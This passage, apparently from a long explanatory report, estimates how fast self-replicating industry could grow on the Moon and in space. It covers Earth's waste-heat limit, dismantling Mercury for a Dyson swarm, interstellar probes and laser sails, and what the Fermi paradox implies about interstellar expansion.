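The tables describe industry that has air, water, roads and thousands of suppliers. They also assume that halving the inputs always halves the output, so an economy of any size grows at the same rate. A 100-tonne seed can't simply be American industry scaled down, because a chip plant below a certain size can't make chips. Until the seed could make nearly everything it needed, the supply of imports would limit how fast it grew.

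Industry would take longer to double in size on the Moon than on Earth because of dust, two-week nights and long waits for missing parts. Refining a kilogram of metal there would also take roughly four times as much energy as making a kilogram of steel on Earth.

Other things would speed growth up. A factory in constant sunlight wouldn't need batteries, and dropping them from Binder's solar-powered economy cuts the doubling time from 18 months to about 12. The owner wouldn't have to buy land, deal with neighbours' objections or build to withstand storms. With no local population to feed, the owner could also reinvest everything, which cuts the doubling time in the emergency column of the table from 26 months to 14.

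In the two-industry example, growth depends heavily on how much each machine produces and how quickly it wears out. If lunar conditions halved each machine's output, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to about three. If they cut output to a third and doubled the rate of wear, it would rise to 31 years, and slightly worse conditions would make the industry shrink. A doubling time of several years therefore seems a more sensible guess for early lunar industry than one year, though growth could speed up once the machines are adapted to the Moon.

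### Why growth on Earth runs into heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or some 121,000 terawatts. One percent of that is about 1,200 terawatts:

doublings = log2(1,200 ÷ 20) ≈ 6

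That would heat the planet by about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give for human greenhouse gases now. Their formula for the warming, for a planet with an average temperature of 288 kelvins, is:

warming in °C = 288 × ((1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1)

| Doublings from 20 terawatts | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
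|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 8% | 6 °C |
| 12 | 67% | 40 °C |

These figures leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, so the real warming would probably be greater. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse in biodiversity. The planet could start losing its water to space at around 42 °C.

World energy use has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1964. Six doublings would take some 190 years at that rate, but only six years if energy use doubled every year. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. That seems right for limits such as the speed of light, but waste heat could stop the growth within about a decade of its start.

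Several measures could delay the limit. Greater efficiency would help a little, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, so it would allow heavy industry about one more doubling. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear or fossil power because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But at 20 percent efficiency in sunny places, generating 1,200 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa, and the next doubling would need as much again. People could also reflect more sunlight back into space, but the amount reflected would have to double along with the industry. Beaming power down from orbit would make the problem worse, because it would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

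The lasting solution to waste heat is to move industry into space, where factories can radiate it without warming Earth. This is the strongest economic reason to expect industry to spread outward. The case for mining platinum or selling propellant depends on prices that cheaper supplies could undercut, but no improvement in technology removes waste heat. Collectors orbiting the Sun would also leave room for industry to double dozens more times.

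The argument applies only if people or AI systems want that much growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is between three and four doublings, which Earth could accommodate. Demand beyond that might come from military rivalry or AI. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050 if its consumption keeps growing at the recent rate of 15 percent a year, and they call solar collection in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, which sells rockets, but he and Nachtrieb accept that expensive energy or more efficient chips could slow the growth.

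The harm from waste heat also falls on everyone, as it does with carbon dioxide, so a factory's owner bears only a tiny part of it. An owner would still choose a cheap site in a desert over an expensive one on the Moon, unless governments taxed or limited the heat.

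## How long would it take to capture much of the Sun's energy?

The Sun radiates about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use, so industry in space could keep doubling long after waste heat had stopped it on Earth. To capture much of that energy, machines would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. Estimates of the time needed range from a few years to well over a thousand. The longest comes from *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such structures around other stars, which compares the job with building cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. The comparison is a poor guide to self-replicating machines, because they could build more of themselves to speed up the work.

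### Why a swarm and not a shell

People often picture a solid shell around the Sun, but Dyson had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. A solid shell wouldn't be in orbit, so only its own strength could stop it from collapsing under the Sun's gravity:

stress = density × G × mass of the Sun ÷ (2 × radius of the shell)

An iron shell around the Sun at Mercury's distance would be under a stress of about 9 × 10^12 pascals, thousands of times more than the strongest steel can bear. Thickening the shell wouldn't help, because its weight would increase in proportion to its strength. The shell would also drift. The Sun's pulls on its different sides cancel exactly, so nothing would bring it back to the centre after a small nudge, and eventually it would hit the Sun.

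Separate collectors avoid both problems. Each one falls freely around the Sun, so it needs little strength. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* adds that if the satellites are plain mirrors, the complicated equipment can stay on or near a planet, where its owners can keep upgrading it.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sets out the best-known construction plan, which is to mine Mercury for material to build a swarm of solar collectors that would power launches to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury because it is rich in iron and close to the Sun.

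A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would be 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would be thin mirrors on struts, focusing sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. They would have a mass of about 1.3 kilograms per kilowatt of useful power. The solar panels in Forethought's most optimistic estimate would do about as well if they could withstand the heat at that distance, where sunlight is 6.6 times stronger than at the Earth.

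Machines would dig up rock and throw it off the planet with mass drivers. Factories would turn it into collectors, and the collectors would beam power back to Mercury for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- solar panels covering one square kilometre of Mercury supply the first power;
- a third of the sunlight that each collector catches becomes useful power on Mercury;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes on refining, other work and losses;
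- material takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The process is so fast because a collector repays its own mass many times over. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so for each square metre of collector:

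power for lifting = 9,000 watts × ⅓ × ⅒ = 300 watts

mass lifted in five years = 300 watts × 158 million seconds ÷ 9 million joules ≈ 5,300 kilograms

new collector = 5,300 × ½ ÷ 3.92 ≈ 670 square metres

The five years is therefore a delay, although people often describe it as a doubling time. The swarm would double every eight or nine months on average. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere requires about 55 doublings, which would take about 275 years if each took five years.

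### What happens with other inputs

A simplified version of the calculation, which assumes that each kilogram always takes nine megajoules to lift, gives 36 years instead of 31. That is close enough for testing the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the plan | Years to lift the material |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Collectors take one year to make and place | 10 |
| Collectors take one month | Under 2 |
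| Collectors weigh a tenth as much | 24 |
| Each kilogram needs ten times the energy | 59 |
| Factories can double only once a year | 55 |
| Factories can double only every two years | 110 |

Starting with a thousandth of a square kilometre of solar panels would add only about seven years.

Jordan Stone, who writes about space and the long-term future, has redone the calculation to include refining costs, use material from asteroids and place the collectors nearer the Sun. Stone considers five years far too long, and guesses that advanced robots could turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks. A shortage of something like onboard computers or thruster propellant might then limit the speed of construction. Stone has not published the model, partly out of concern about the consequences of showing that a swarm is easier to build than people thought, so nobody else can check it.

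The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied with simpler arithmetic. An industry that started with a million tonnes of equipment would have to grow about 100-trillion-fold to match Mercury's mass, which takes about 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would take about four years. He acknowledged that this calculation ignores heat. The calculation also assumes that industry doubles about 12 times as fast as Binder estimates for automated industry on Earth.

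Stone objects that Armstrong and Sandberg do not account for refining material or building infrastructure. Their plan does seem to allow enough energy for refining. For each kilogram, it spends nine megajoules on lifting and leaves 81 for everything else. Refining half of that kilogram would take about 47 megajoules, at the 26 kilowatt-hours per kilogram implied by the lunar robot-swarm model.

A bigger problem is that the plan includes no mass or construction time for the diggers and mass drivers. To remove most of Mercury in four years, these machines would have to dig up and launch roughly 100 tonnes an hour from every square metre of its surface. It therefore seems more sensible to base an estimate on factories that double every year or two than on the original inputs. This gives 55 to 110 years, counted from when a self-sustaining machine industry is running on Mercury.

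### Can Mercury stay cool enough?

Beaming a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury would also heat the planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if all the Sun's power ended up as heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 K. Launch equipment would melt at a far lower temperature, since even the most heat-resistant material melts at about 4,000 K.

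The limit follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law. At 1,000 K, already very hot for machinery, Mercury's whole surface can radiate about 4 × 10^18 watts. Taking the planet apart requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules for lifting alone. If a tenth of that became heat on the surface:

time = 1.8 × 10^29 joules ÷ 4 × 10^18 watts ≈ 4.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,400 years

The table gives the minimum time for three swarms. The second catches 1 percent of the Sun's light. The third catches all of it, with collectors that weigh only 1.53 grams per square metre. For the second and third swarms, machines lift two kilograms of rock for each kilogram of collector.

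| Heat left on Mercury, as a share of the lifting energy | Full swarm, 3.92 kg per square metre | 1 percent swarm, 3.92 kg per square metre | Full swarm, 1.53 g per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 years | 2 years | 1 month |
| 10% | 1,400 years | 24 years | 1 year |
| 100% | 14,000 years | 240 years | 9 years |

The bottom row shows the result for a launcher that is 50 percent efficient, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for launching their probes. The original schedule could be kept only if less than one part in 3,000 of the lifting energy stayed behind as heat. The times in the first column are also somewhat optimistic, because Mercury's surface would shrink as machines dug it away. Allowing for that makes them about two-thirds longer.

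Refining would have to happen in space, because if the other 81 megajoules per kilogram also turned into heat on the ground, the planet would take about 200,000 years to radiate it away.

Running the machines hotter, at 4,000 K, would cut the time from 14,000 years to about 55, but the rock would boil at around 3,000 K. The blog post considers several other remedies, including launching from tungsten barges on a sea of lava and hanging radiators from rings around the planet, and is pessimistic about most of them.

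A more practical remedy might be to use the cargo as a coolant. A kilogram of rock launched 500 degrees hotter than it started carries away about a quarter of a megajoule, or nearly 3 percent of the energy needed to lift it. In principle, this could remove all the heat from a launcher that wasted 1 percent of its energy, but not from one that wasted 10 percent.

### Lighter collectors

The last column of the table shows that the best way round the heat limit is to use much less material. The figure of 1.53 grams per square metre comes from *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026). At that weight, the gentle push of sunlight on a perfect mirror exactly balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the mirror could hover motionless at almost any distance from the Sun. A black collector, which absorbs light instead of reflecting it,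 gets half the push and would have to weigh half as much.

A full sphere of such mirrors at Mercury's distance would weigh about 6 × 10^19 kilograms, or a five-thousandth of Mercury's mass. The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, so a few percent of it would be enough. Lifting material off Ceres, the largest body in the belt, takes about a seventieth as much energy per kilogram as lifting it off Mercury, and many separate asteroids can shed heat more easily than one planet.

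The collectors would have to move inward from the asteroid belt, though, perhaps using the pressure of sunlight to steer. Sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so a full sphere there would need about 50 times the area and more material than the whole belt contains.

Nobody knows how to make a working collector that weighs only 1.53 grams per square metre. That is about a fiftieth of the weight of office paper, and it would have to include the solar cells, wiring, steering and equipment to send power somewhere useful. But even collectors of 40 grams per square metre, rather than 3.92 kilograms, would cut the material, and therefore the heat, about a hundredfold.

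### Keeping the collectors apart

The collectors could also destroy one another. Every orbit is centred on the Sun, so collectors that cover its poles must cross the plane of those that circle its equator. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how often collectors on random orbits would collide:

time between collisions for each collector ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × share of the Sun's light covered)

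For a full swarm at the Earth's distance, that is 0.16 years, or about two months. The destruction would be much faster. Orbital speed there is 30 kilometres a second, and an impact at about a third of a kilometre a second can break up an object somewhat stronger than today's satellites. Fragments from the first crashes blast craters in other collectors, and some of the debris from those craters is large enough to shatter a whole collector. In Lacki's simulations this chain reaction would wreck the swarm in 0.0063 years, or a little over two days. At Mercury's distance, where the collectors would orbit faster, the same formulas give about six hours.

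Lacki suggests placing the collectors in nested circular rings rather than random orbits. Each ring would be at its own distance from the Sun and tilted slightly more than the last, so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. This arrangement would last far longer, but Jupiter's gravity would gradually stretch the steeply tilted orbits until they crossed others, and would destroy an unattended swarm within several hundred thousand years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025). Uneven pressure from sunlight could act sooner. By Lacki's formula, it might noticeably shift collectors of 3.92 kilograms per square metre near Mercury in as little as 200 years.

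Lacki asked how long astronomers could expect to see an alien swarm after its builders had gone, so the result doesn't show that a swarm under active control would fail. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that collectors would have ample energy for small course corrections, and Lacki considers repair robots that copy themselves and recycle the wreckage. But the control system would have to steer an enormous number of objects and could never stop working for long. A faulty software update sent to every collector would be far more dangerous than the same mistake in a factory.

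Hovering collectors might avoid much of this, because they don't orbit and so needn't cross paths. A single hovering collector has nothing to hold it in place, but McInnes shows that a dense cloud of them could be stable. Collectors nearer the Sun block some of the light, so one that drifts outward gets less push from sunlight and falls back, while one that drifts inward gets more and rises. The model assumes that the cloud is uniform and that each collector keeps facing the same way. If a collector near Mercury's distance turned edge-on to the Sun, it would lose its support and fall into the Sun in about 16 days.

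### A millionth of the Sun's output

Even a small part of a full swarm could supply an enormous amount of energy. The smallest serious proposal would put mirrors around Mars. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm*, a version of the Mars study mentioned above, estimates that 5.5 billion satellites could supply 18.35 terawatts, the world's power use in 2019, within fifty years of the start of construction. That is about one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output.

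A swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would supply about 1.3 × 10^20 watts at the one-third efficiency Armstrong and Sandberg assume, which is about six million times as much power as humans use now. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, its collectors would weigh 165 trillion tonnes. A single asteroid about 60 kilometres across could provide the material.

| | A millionth of the Sun's light | All of it |
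|---|---|---|
| Doublings from one square kilometre | 35 | 55 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs, simplified | 22 years | 36 years |
| Factories double every year | 35 years | 55 years |
| Factories double every five years | 176 years | 276 years |
| Minimum time to shed heat, if 10 percent stays on Mercury | 1 day | 1,400 years |

The smaller swarm takes nearly two-thirds as long because most of the doublings happen while the industry is still small. But it almost completely avoids the other problems. Even if as much energy turned into heat as went into lifting, Mercury could radiate that heat away in about nine days. The collectors could all orbit in the same plane and direction, in a few hundred nested rings, so none would cross another's path at high speed.

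It would also have little effect on the Earth. A millionth of a full swarm's collectors, spread evenly, would dim the Sun by a millionth. A full swarm of solar panels outside the Earth's orbit would trap heat and warm the planet by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A full swarm at Mercury's distance would instead block the Earth's sunlight, unless each collector turned edge-on as it passed between the Sun and the Earth.

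If the collectors lasted 20 years, machines would still have to replace about eight trillion tonnes of them a year, roughly 80 times the mass of all the material people now extract from the Earth. Industry on Earth could never supply that much, so even the smaller swarm would depend on machines in space making nearly all their own replacements.

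## Could machines reach other stars and build there?

Even a small Dyson swarm would supply enough power to send machines to other stars. The energy a spacecraft needs depends on its mass and speed:

energy = mass × c² × (1 ÷ √(1 − v² ÷ c²) − 1)

Here v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light. The table applies the formula to the two payloads that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, a self-replicating machine of 30 grams and one of 500 tonnes, which they treat as an upper limit. The last two columns show how long humanity takes to use that much energy, at 633 exajoules a year.

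| Speed | Joules per kilogram | 30 grams | 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 × 10^14 | 0.7 seconds | 4 months |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^16 | 21 seconds | 11 years |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10^17 | 14 minutes | 430 years |

In about two seconds, a swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light could supply the energy to send 500 tonnes at 10 percent of light speed. But these figures cover only the payload, not losses in the launcher or anything the craft needs to slow down.

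### Getting up to speed

Chemical rockets are hopeless for interstellar travel. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, a rocket would need a starting mass e^6,800 times its final mass to reach 10 percent of light speed. That ratio has almost 3,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Fusion fuel holds millions of times more energy per kilogram than chemical fuel, so the exhaust can leave much faster. Nobody has built a fusion engine, but in the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed a probe called Daedalus that would use one. It would have weighed 54,000 tonnes, 50,000 of them fuel, and flown past another star at 12 percent of light speed.

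A laser sail leaves the engine and the fuel at home. Light carries momentum, so a beam pushes on a perfect mirror with a force of:

force = 2 × beam power ÷ c

A 100-gigawatt beam would push on the sail with about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. If all the light hits the sail, that is enough to bring a two-gram craft to 20 percent of light speed in about three minutes. Most of the energy is wasted, because light that bounces off a slow-moving mirror keeps nearly all of its energy.

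The third option is an electromagnetic track, like the lunar mass driver but far longer. A probe accelerating at 10,000 g would need 4.6 million kilometres of track to reach 10 percent of light speed, or 12 times the distance to the Moon. To reach 50 percent, it would need about 140 million kilometres, nearly the distance to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a track or a beam would launch their probes with 50 percent efficiency, but they don't design one.

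### Breakthrough Starshot

Breakthrough Starshot is the best-known attempt to develop a laser sail. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million. An array of 100 million small lasers on the ground would push a sail four or five metres wide for about ten minutes. The few-gram craft would fly past Alpha Centauri about 20 years later and send back about 100 kilobytes of data.

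Starshot is now on hold, according to its director, Pete Worden. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* calls the plan abandoned and reports that most of the money seems never to have arrived. Benford (2026), who led the project's sail team for several years, disagrees in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, saying that Starshot paused in 2024 after a first phase that was meant only to look for fatal flaws and found none. Benford estimates that this phase cost about $25 million. The two accounts differ less about the technology, since Benford accepts that the solutions are still concepts and need experiments.

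The largest gap is in the laser array. Its size and power are about five orders of magnitude beyond anything that exists, according to Benford's *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026). Researchers have kept the light waves from tens of lasers in step, but only in a laboratory. A 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion at the current price of laser power, which Scientific American gives as $100 a watt, and $5 billion at 5 cents a watt. Kelvin Long, an engineer who joined the project early, told the magazine that a launch might be 30 or 40 years away.

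The sails are also at an early stage. Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, describes a reflective sheet 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square. A sail five metres across would need more than 5,000 times that area. Researchers at Texas A&M University have used lasers to steer devices in three dimensions, but the devices were smaller than the width of a hair (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Say They’ve Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri*).

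Starshot's craft would fly past their target star without stopping, so even a successful mission wouldn't build anything there. At 20 percent of light speed, they would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 42 minutes.

### Why stopping is harder

A launcher can stay at home and be as big as its owner likes, but the brakes have to make the journey. The launcher must therefore accelerate the brakes and their fuel as well as the payload. For a rocket that brakes from speed v with an exhaust speed of C, the rocket equation, corrected for speeds near that of light, becomes:

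launch mass ÷ arriving mass = ((1 + v ÷ c) ÷ (1 − v ÷ c))^(c ÷ 2C)

The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds and shows how many kilograms must leave home for each kilogram that comes to rest.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | Braking from 10% | From 50% | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 4% of light speed | 13 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10^29 |
| Fusion | 8.4% | 3.3 | 670 | 450,000 | 40 trillion |
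| Antimatter | 57% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 7 | 107 |

These exhaust speeds assume nearly perfect engines. The fission rocket, for example, has to split 90 percent of its uranium. If it split only 45 percent, the launch mass for a probe braking from half of light speed would rise about 300-fold. A fission engine also couldn't keep running until only the 30-gram payload was left, because a chain reaction takes most of a kilogram of uranium-235 even in ideal conditions. Antimatter would work far better, but physicists have made only billionths of a gram of it.

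Slow, heavy probes are much more plausible. With the fusion engine in the table, 500 tonnes arriving at 10 percent of light speed would need a launch mass of about 1,650 tonnes. Launching it would take as much energy as humanity uses in 14 months. The Daedalus study predicted a lower exhaust speed, about 3.3 percent of light speed, which would raise the launch mass to about 10,000 tonnes, still only a hundred or so Starship loads.

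A craft might also brake without fuel. A laser at the destination could slow it, but an earlier mission would have to build the laser. A beam from home would spread too much. Light from an array a kilometre wide would cover a patch tens of thousands of kilometres across by the time it reached Alpha Centauri. The best prospect may be a magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out to keep their assumptions cautious. If it works, it would remove the need for much of the fuel listed in the table, but the drag would fade as the craft slowed, so a small rocket would have to do the final braking.

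### Dust and breakdowns

At 10 percent of light speed, a speck of dust a tenth of a millimetre across would hit with about 700 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a hand grenade. At 99 percent, a speck a hundredth of a millimetre across would do the same damage. A thin sail might survive. Benford cites studies suggesting that gas and dust would pass straight through it almost harmlessly, and the craft could also fly edge-on. A replicator probe and its brakes are bulkier and would need a shield. One proposal is to fly a light, disposable shield ahead of the probe to strip the electrons from incoming particles, so that a magnetic field on the probe can push them aside.

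The other danger is that the machine simply wears out:

chance of arriving in working order = (1 − yearly chance of failure)^years

Suppose a probe has a 1 percent chance of a fatal fault each year. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, so a probe at 10 percent of light speed would take 42 years, and about two-thirds of such probes would survive. At 1 percent of light speed the trip would take 420 years and only 1.4 percent would survive. The sender would then have to launch about 320 probes for a 99 percent chance that at least one arrived working, if they failed independently, but a shared design flaw could destroy the whole fleet.

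The Voyager, Pioneer and New Horizons probes are leaving the Solar System for good, which shows that slow interstellar flight needs no new physics (Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025, *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*). But nobody designed them to work for the 10,000 years or more that it would take to reach a star, and the Voyagers will run out of power within about a decade. A nonprofit group now wants to launch a $15 million probe by the end of 2029 that would reach Alpha Centauri in about 80,000 years (Boyle, 2026, *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe*). For half of such probes to be working on arrival, the yearly chance of failure would have to be about one in 115,000.

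Power is a problem even on a 420-year trip. The plutonium in today's deep-space probes loses half its heat every 88 years, so less than 4 percent would be left on arrival. A probe could shut down almost completely and restart using light from the destination star, but it would need a clock that kept running to switch it back on. A 500-tonne craft, unlike a 30-gram one, could carry a workshop and replace worn parts along the way.

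### Starting with no help

A probe that reached another star would have to make everything it needed out of local materials from the start, because it could get neither supplies nor timely advice from home.

The 500-tonne figure comes from a probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fusion fuel slowly. The 30-gram figure is based on a comparison with acorns, which can weigh as little as a gram yet use sunlight to build oak trees that make more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that 30 grams should be enough for a similar machine with an AI and manipulator arms. They estimate that the AI and all the blueprints would fit in a few grams of very dense memory.

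If a 30-gram probe worked, its small size would hardly matter, because at one doubling a year it would take only about 22 years to match the mass of NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed. But an acorn starts with air, liquid water and soil at a comfortable temperature, and it makes only more oak. The probe would have to make solar cells, furnaces, chips and launchers on a bare asteroid, and even NASA's seed could not be made much smaller than 100 tonnes.

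The probe would at least find familiar materials. Ellery notes that the rocky debris falling onto several nearby white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, is mainly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like our own asteroids. Building with material from the asteroid belt would therefore be good preparation.

Some parts of the plan are much better supported than others. Physicists have measured the pressure of light, the energy in nuclear fuel and the energy needed to reach high speeds so well that these are hardly in doubt. Shields, engines and long-lived electronics are engineering problems that people could work on inside the Solar System. The replicator is the weakest part, because interstellar spread can't happen without it and nobody has built one, large or small. A self-sustaining machine industry on the Moon would make the 500-tonne replicator much more credible, but it would be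 little evidence that the 30-gram one could work.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg go further and aim their probes at other galaxies. In empty space, a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy. They calculate how long a full Dyson swarm would take to power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach:

| Brakes | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies reached | Probes sent to each | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
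|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The "six hours" in the paper's title is the time needed to power the launch of the fusion probes. Probes without brakes would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the most distant galaxies. The same expansion limits how many galaxies probes can reach, because it carries the others away too fast to catch.

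Each galaxy gets more than one probe because dust would destroy some of them:

probes needed = e^(distance × cross-section × density of dangerous dust)

For the farthest galaxies at 99 percent of light speed, the formula gives about 31 probes, which the paper rounds up to 40. This assumes that each probe fits into a cross-section of one square centimetre. At ten square centimetres, the same formula gives about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. The slower probes face less danger, but for two of them to be enough, each 35-tonne craft, made mostly of uranium, would have to be a rod more than a kilometre long. Shielding could change these results a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and engine efficiency as the weakest parts of the design, and say ten times more large dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

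So the six hours shouldn't be taken as a realistic estimate. The paper's conclusion that a full swarm would have more than enough energy is more robust. Even the 11,400 years for the heaviest fusion probes is short compared with the billions of years they would spend travelling.

### Crossing the galaxy

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. If probes hop from star to star and stop at each one to build more probes, then:

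crossing time = 100,000 ÷ speed + number of hops × pause at each stop

The table lists speeds as fractions of light speed and times in years. It assumes 10,000 hops of 10 light-years each.

| Speed | Pause of 100 years | Pause of 500 years | Pause of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 2 million years | 6 million years | 101 million years |
| 1% | 11 million | 15 million | 110 million |
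| 17 km/s, like Voyager 1 | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.9 billion |

All of these times are short compared with the age of the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years. The crossing would take ten billion years only if the pauses averaged about a million years each. Making enough probes wouldn't add much time either. The galaxy has roughly 250 billion stars, and a population of probes that doubled each generation would reach that number in 38 generations. Probes could also skip most of the pauses by flying directly from a few bases to distant stars.

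The calculation assumes that the spread never stalls. If each settled system founds fewer than one new settlement on average, because probes fail or have too short a range, the spread dies out. Just above that threshold, it can reach a long way and still leave large regions untouched, and the Earth might lie in one of them. Ellery replies that these models describe settlers looking for good homes, whereas a replicating probe needs only rock and energy and would go everywhere. That seems right for reliable probes, but barely reliable ones would behave much more like the settlers.

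### Why is nobody here?

If crossing the galaxy is so quick, machines from an older civilisation have had plenty of time to reach us. The Fermi paradox is that spreading through the galaxy seems feasible, yet we see no sign that anyone has done it. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that the absence of visitors is evidence that the galaxy has no other advanced civilisations. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument with self-replicating probes, since one civilisation could fill the galaxy with them from a single launch.

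People can also read the argument the other way, as a sign that interstellar spread doesn't work. Three things determine how many expansions to expect:

expansions = civilisations that arose early enough × share able to expand × share that did

If nobody has expanded, the product is probably small. The silence alone can't show which of the three numbers is responsible.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman questioned the last number in a 1983 reply to Tipler. They argued that after about 150 generations, unchecked replicators would have consumed the galaxy and begun consuming one another. A sensible civilisation would therefore not build them, and might build machines to hunt down anyone else's. Ellery answers that designers could limit the number of generations and use error-correcting codes to stop the instructions from mutating. Hunter machines wouldn't necessarily eliminate the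 replicators, because in simple models predator and prey numbers rise and fall without the prey dying out.

Sagan and Newman's reply also requires every civilisation to be sensible enough not to build replicators, since one exception could fill the galaxy with them. The reply gives no reason to doubt that replicators are feasible, because its objection is that they would work too well.

### If intelligent life is rare

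According to Ivliev's summary of their paper, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that biologists know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that we could easily be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

This can be true even when the average estimate is high. Suppose the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in 10^20. The average estimate is then five million civilisations. But there is a 50 percent chance that the lower figure is right, in which case the galaxy is almost certainly empty apart from us and the silence needs no further explanation.

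This determines how strongly the silence counts against feasibility. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that interstellar spread is feasible, and believes that if it is, any other civilisation would have left machines we would have noticed. Let r be the chance that no other civilisation arose in time. After taking the silence into account:

chance that it is feasible = r ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 90 percent, the chance of feasibility drops only from 50 to 47 percent. It drops to 33 percent if r is 50 percent, and to 9 percent if r is 10 percent. The silence is strong evidence against feasibility only for people who are confident that intelligent life is common. This evidence is weaker still if a civilisation might choose not to expand, or if its machines would be hard to see.

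### Other galaxies

If probes can cross between galaxies, the absence of other civilisations in the Milky Way would not be enough to explain why no probes have reached us. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models expansions that start at random in different galaxies, grow at a constant speed and make every region they reach unfit for new observers. The model's only inputs are how often expansions start, how fast they travel and when the first could have begun.

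If one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 100 quadrillion, had ever produced an expansion, half the universe would be full by now. This assumes that probes travel at 10 percent of light speed and that none launched in the first 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough, because the volume an expansion fills grows with the cube of its speed. At either speed, ten times as many expansions would fill 99.9 percent of the universe.

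This greatly strengthens the argument against anyone who thinks that civilisations are common and that fast replicating probes are feasible. In the formula above, r becomes the chance that nobody suitable arose in millions of galaxies, which is lower than the chance for one galaxy. But the extension also depends on more technology, including probes that survive for hundreds of millions of years. If probes can't last that long, many civilisations could have spread within their home galaxies without ever leaving them.

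Our own existence is also hard to use as evidence, because new observers can appear only in the parts of the universe that nobody has filled. Even if 99.9 percent were full, they would all live in the remainder and see an empty neighbourhood. Kipping works through two rules for handling this. The first treats us as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, and it implies little about how full the universe is. The second gives more weight to theories that predict more observers. It implies a universe about 63 percent full, because more civilisations mean more observers until their expansion leaves too little room for new ones. Nobody has settled which rule is correct.

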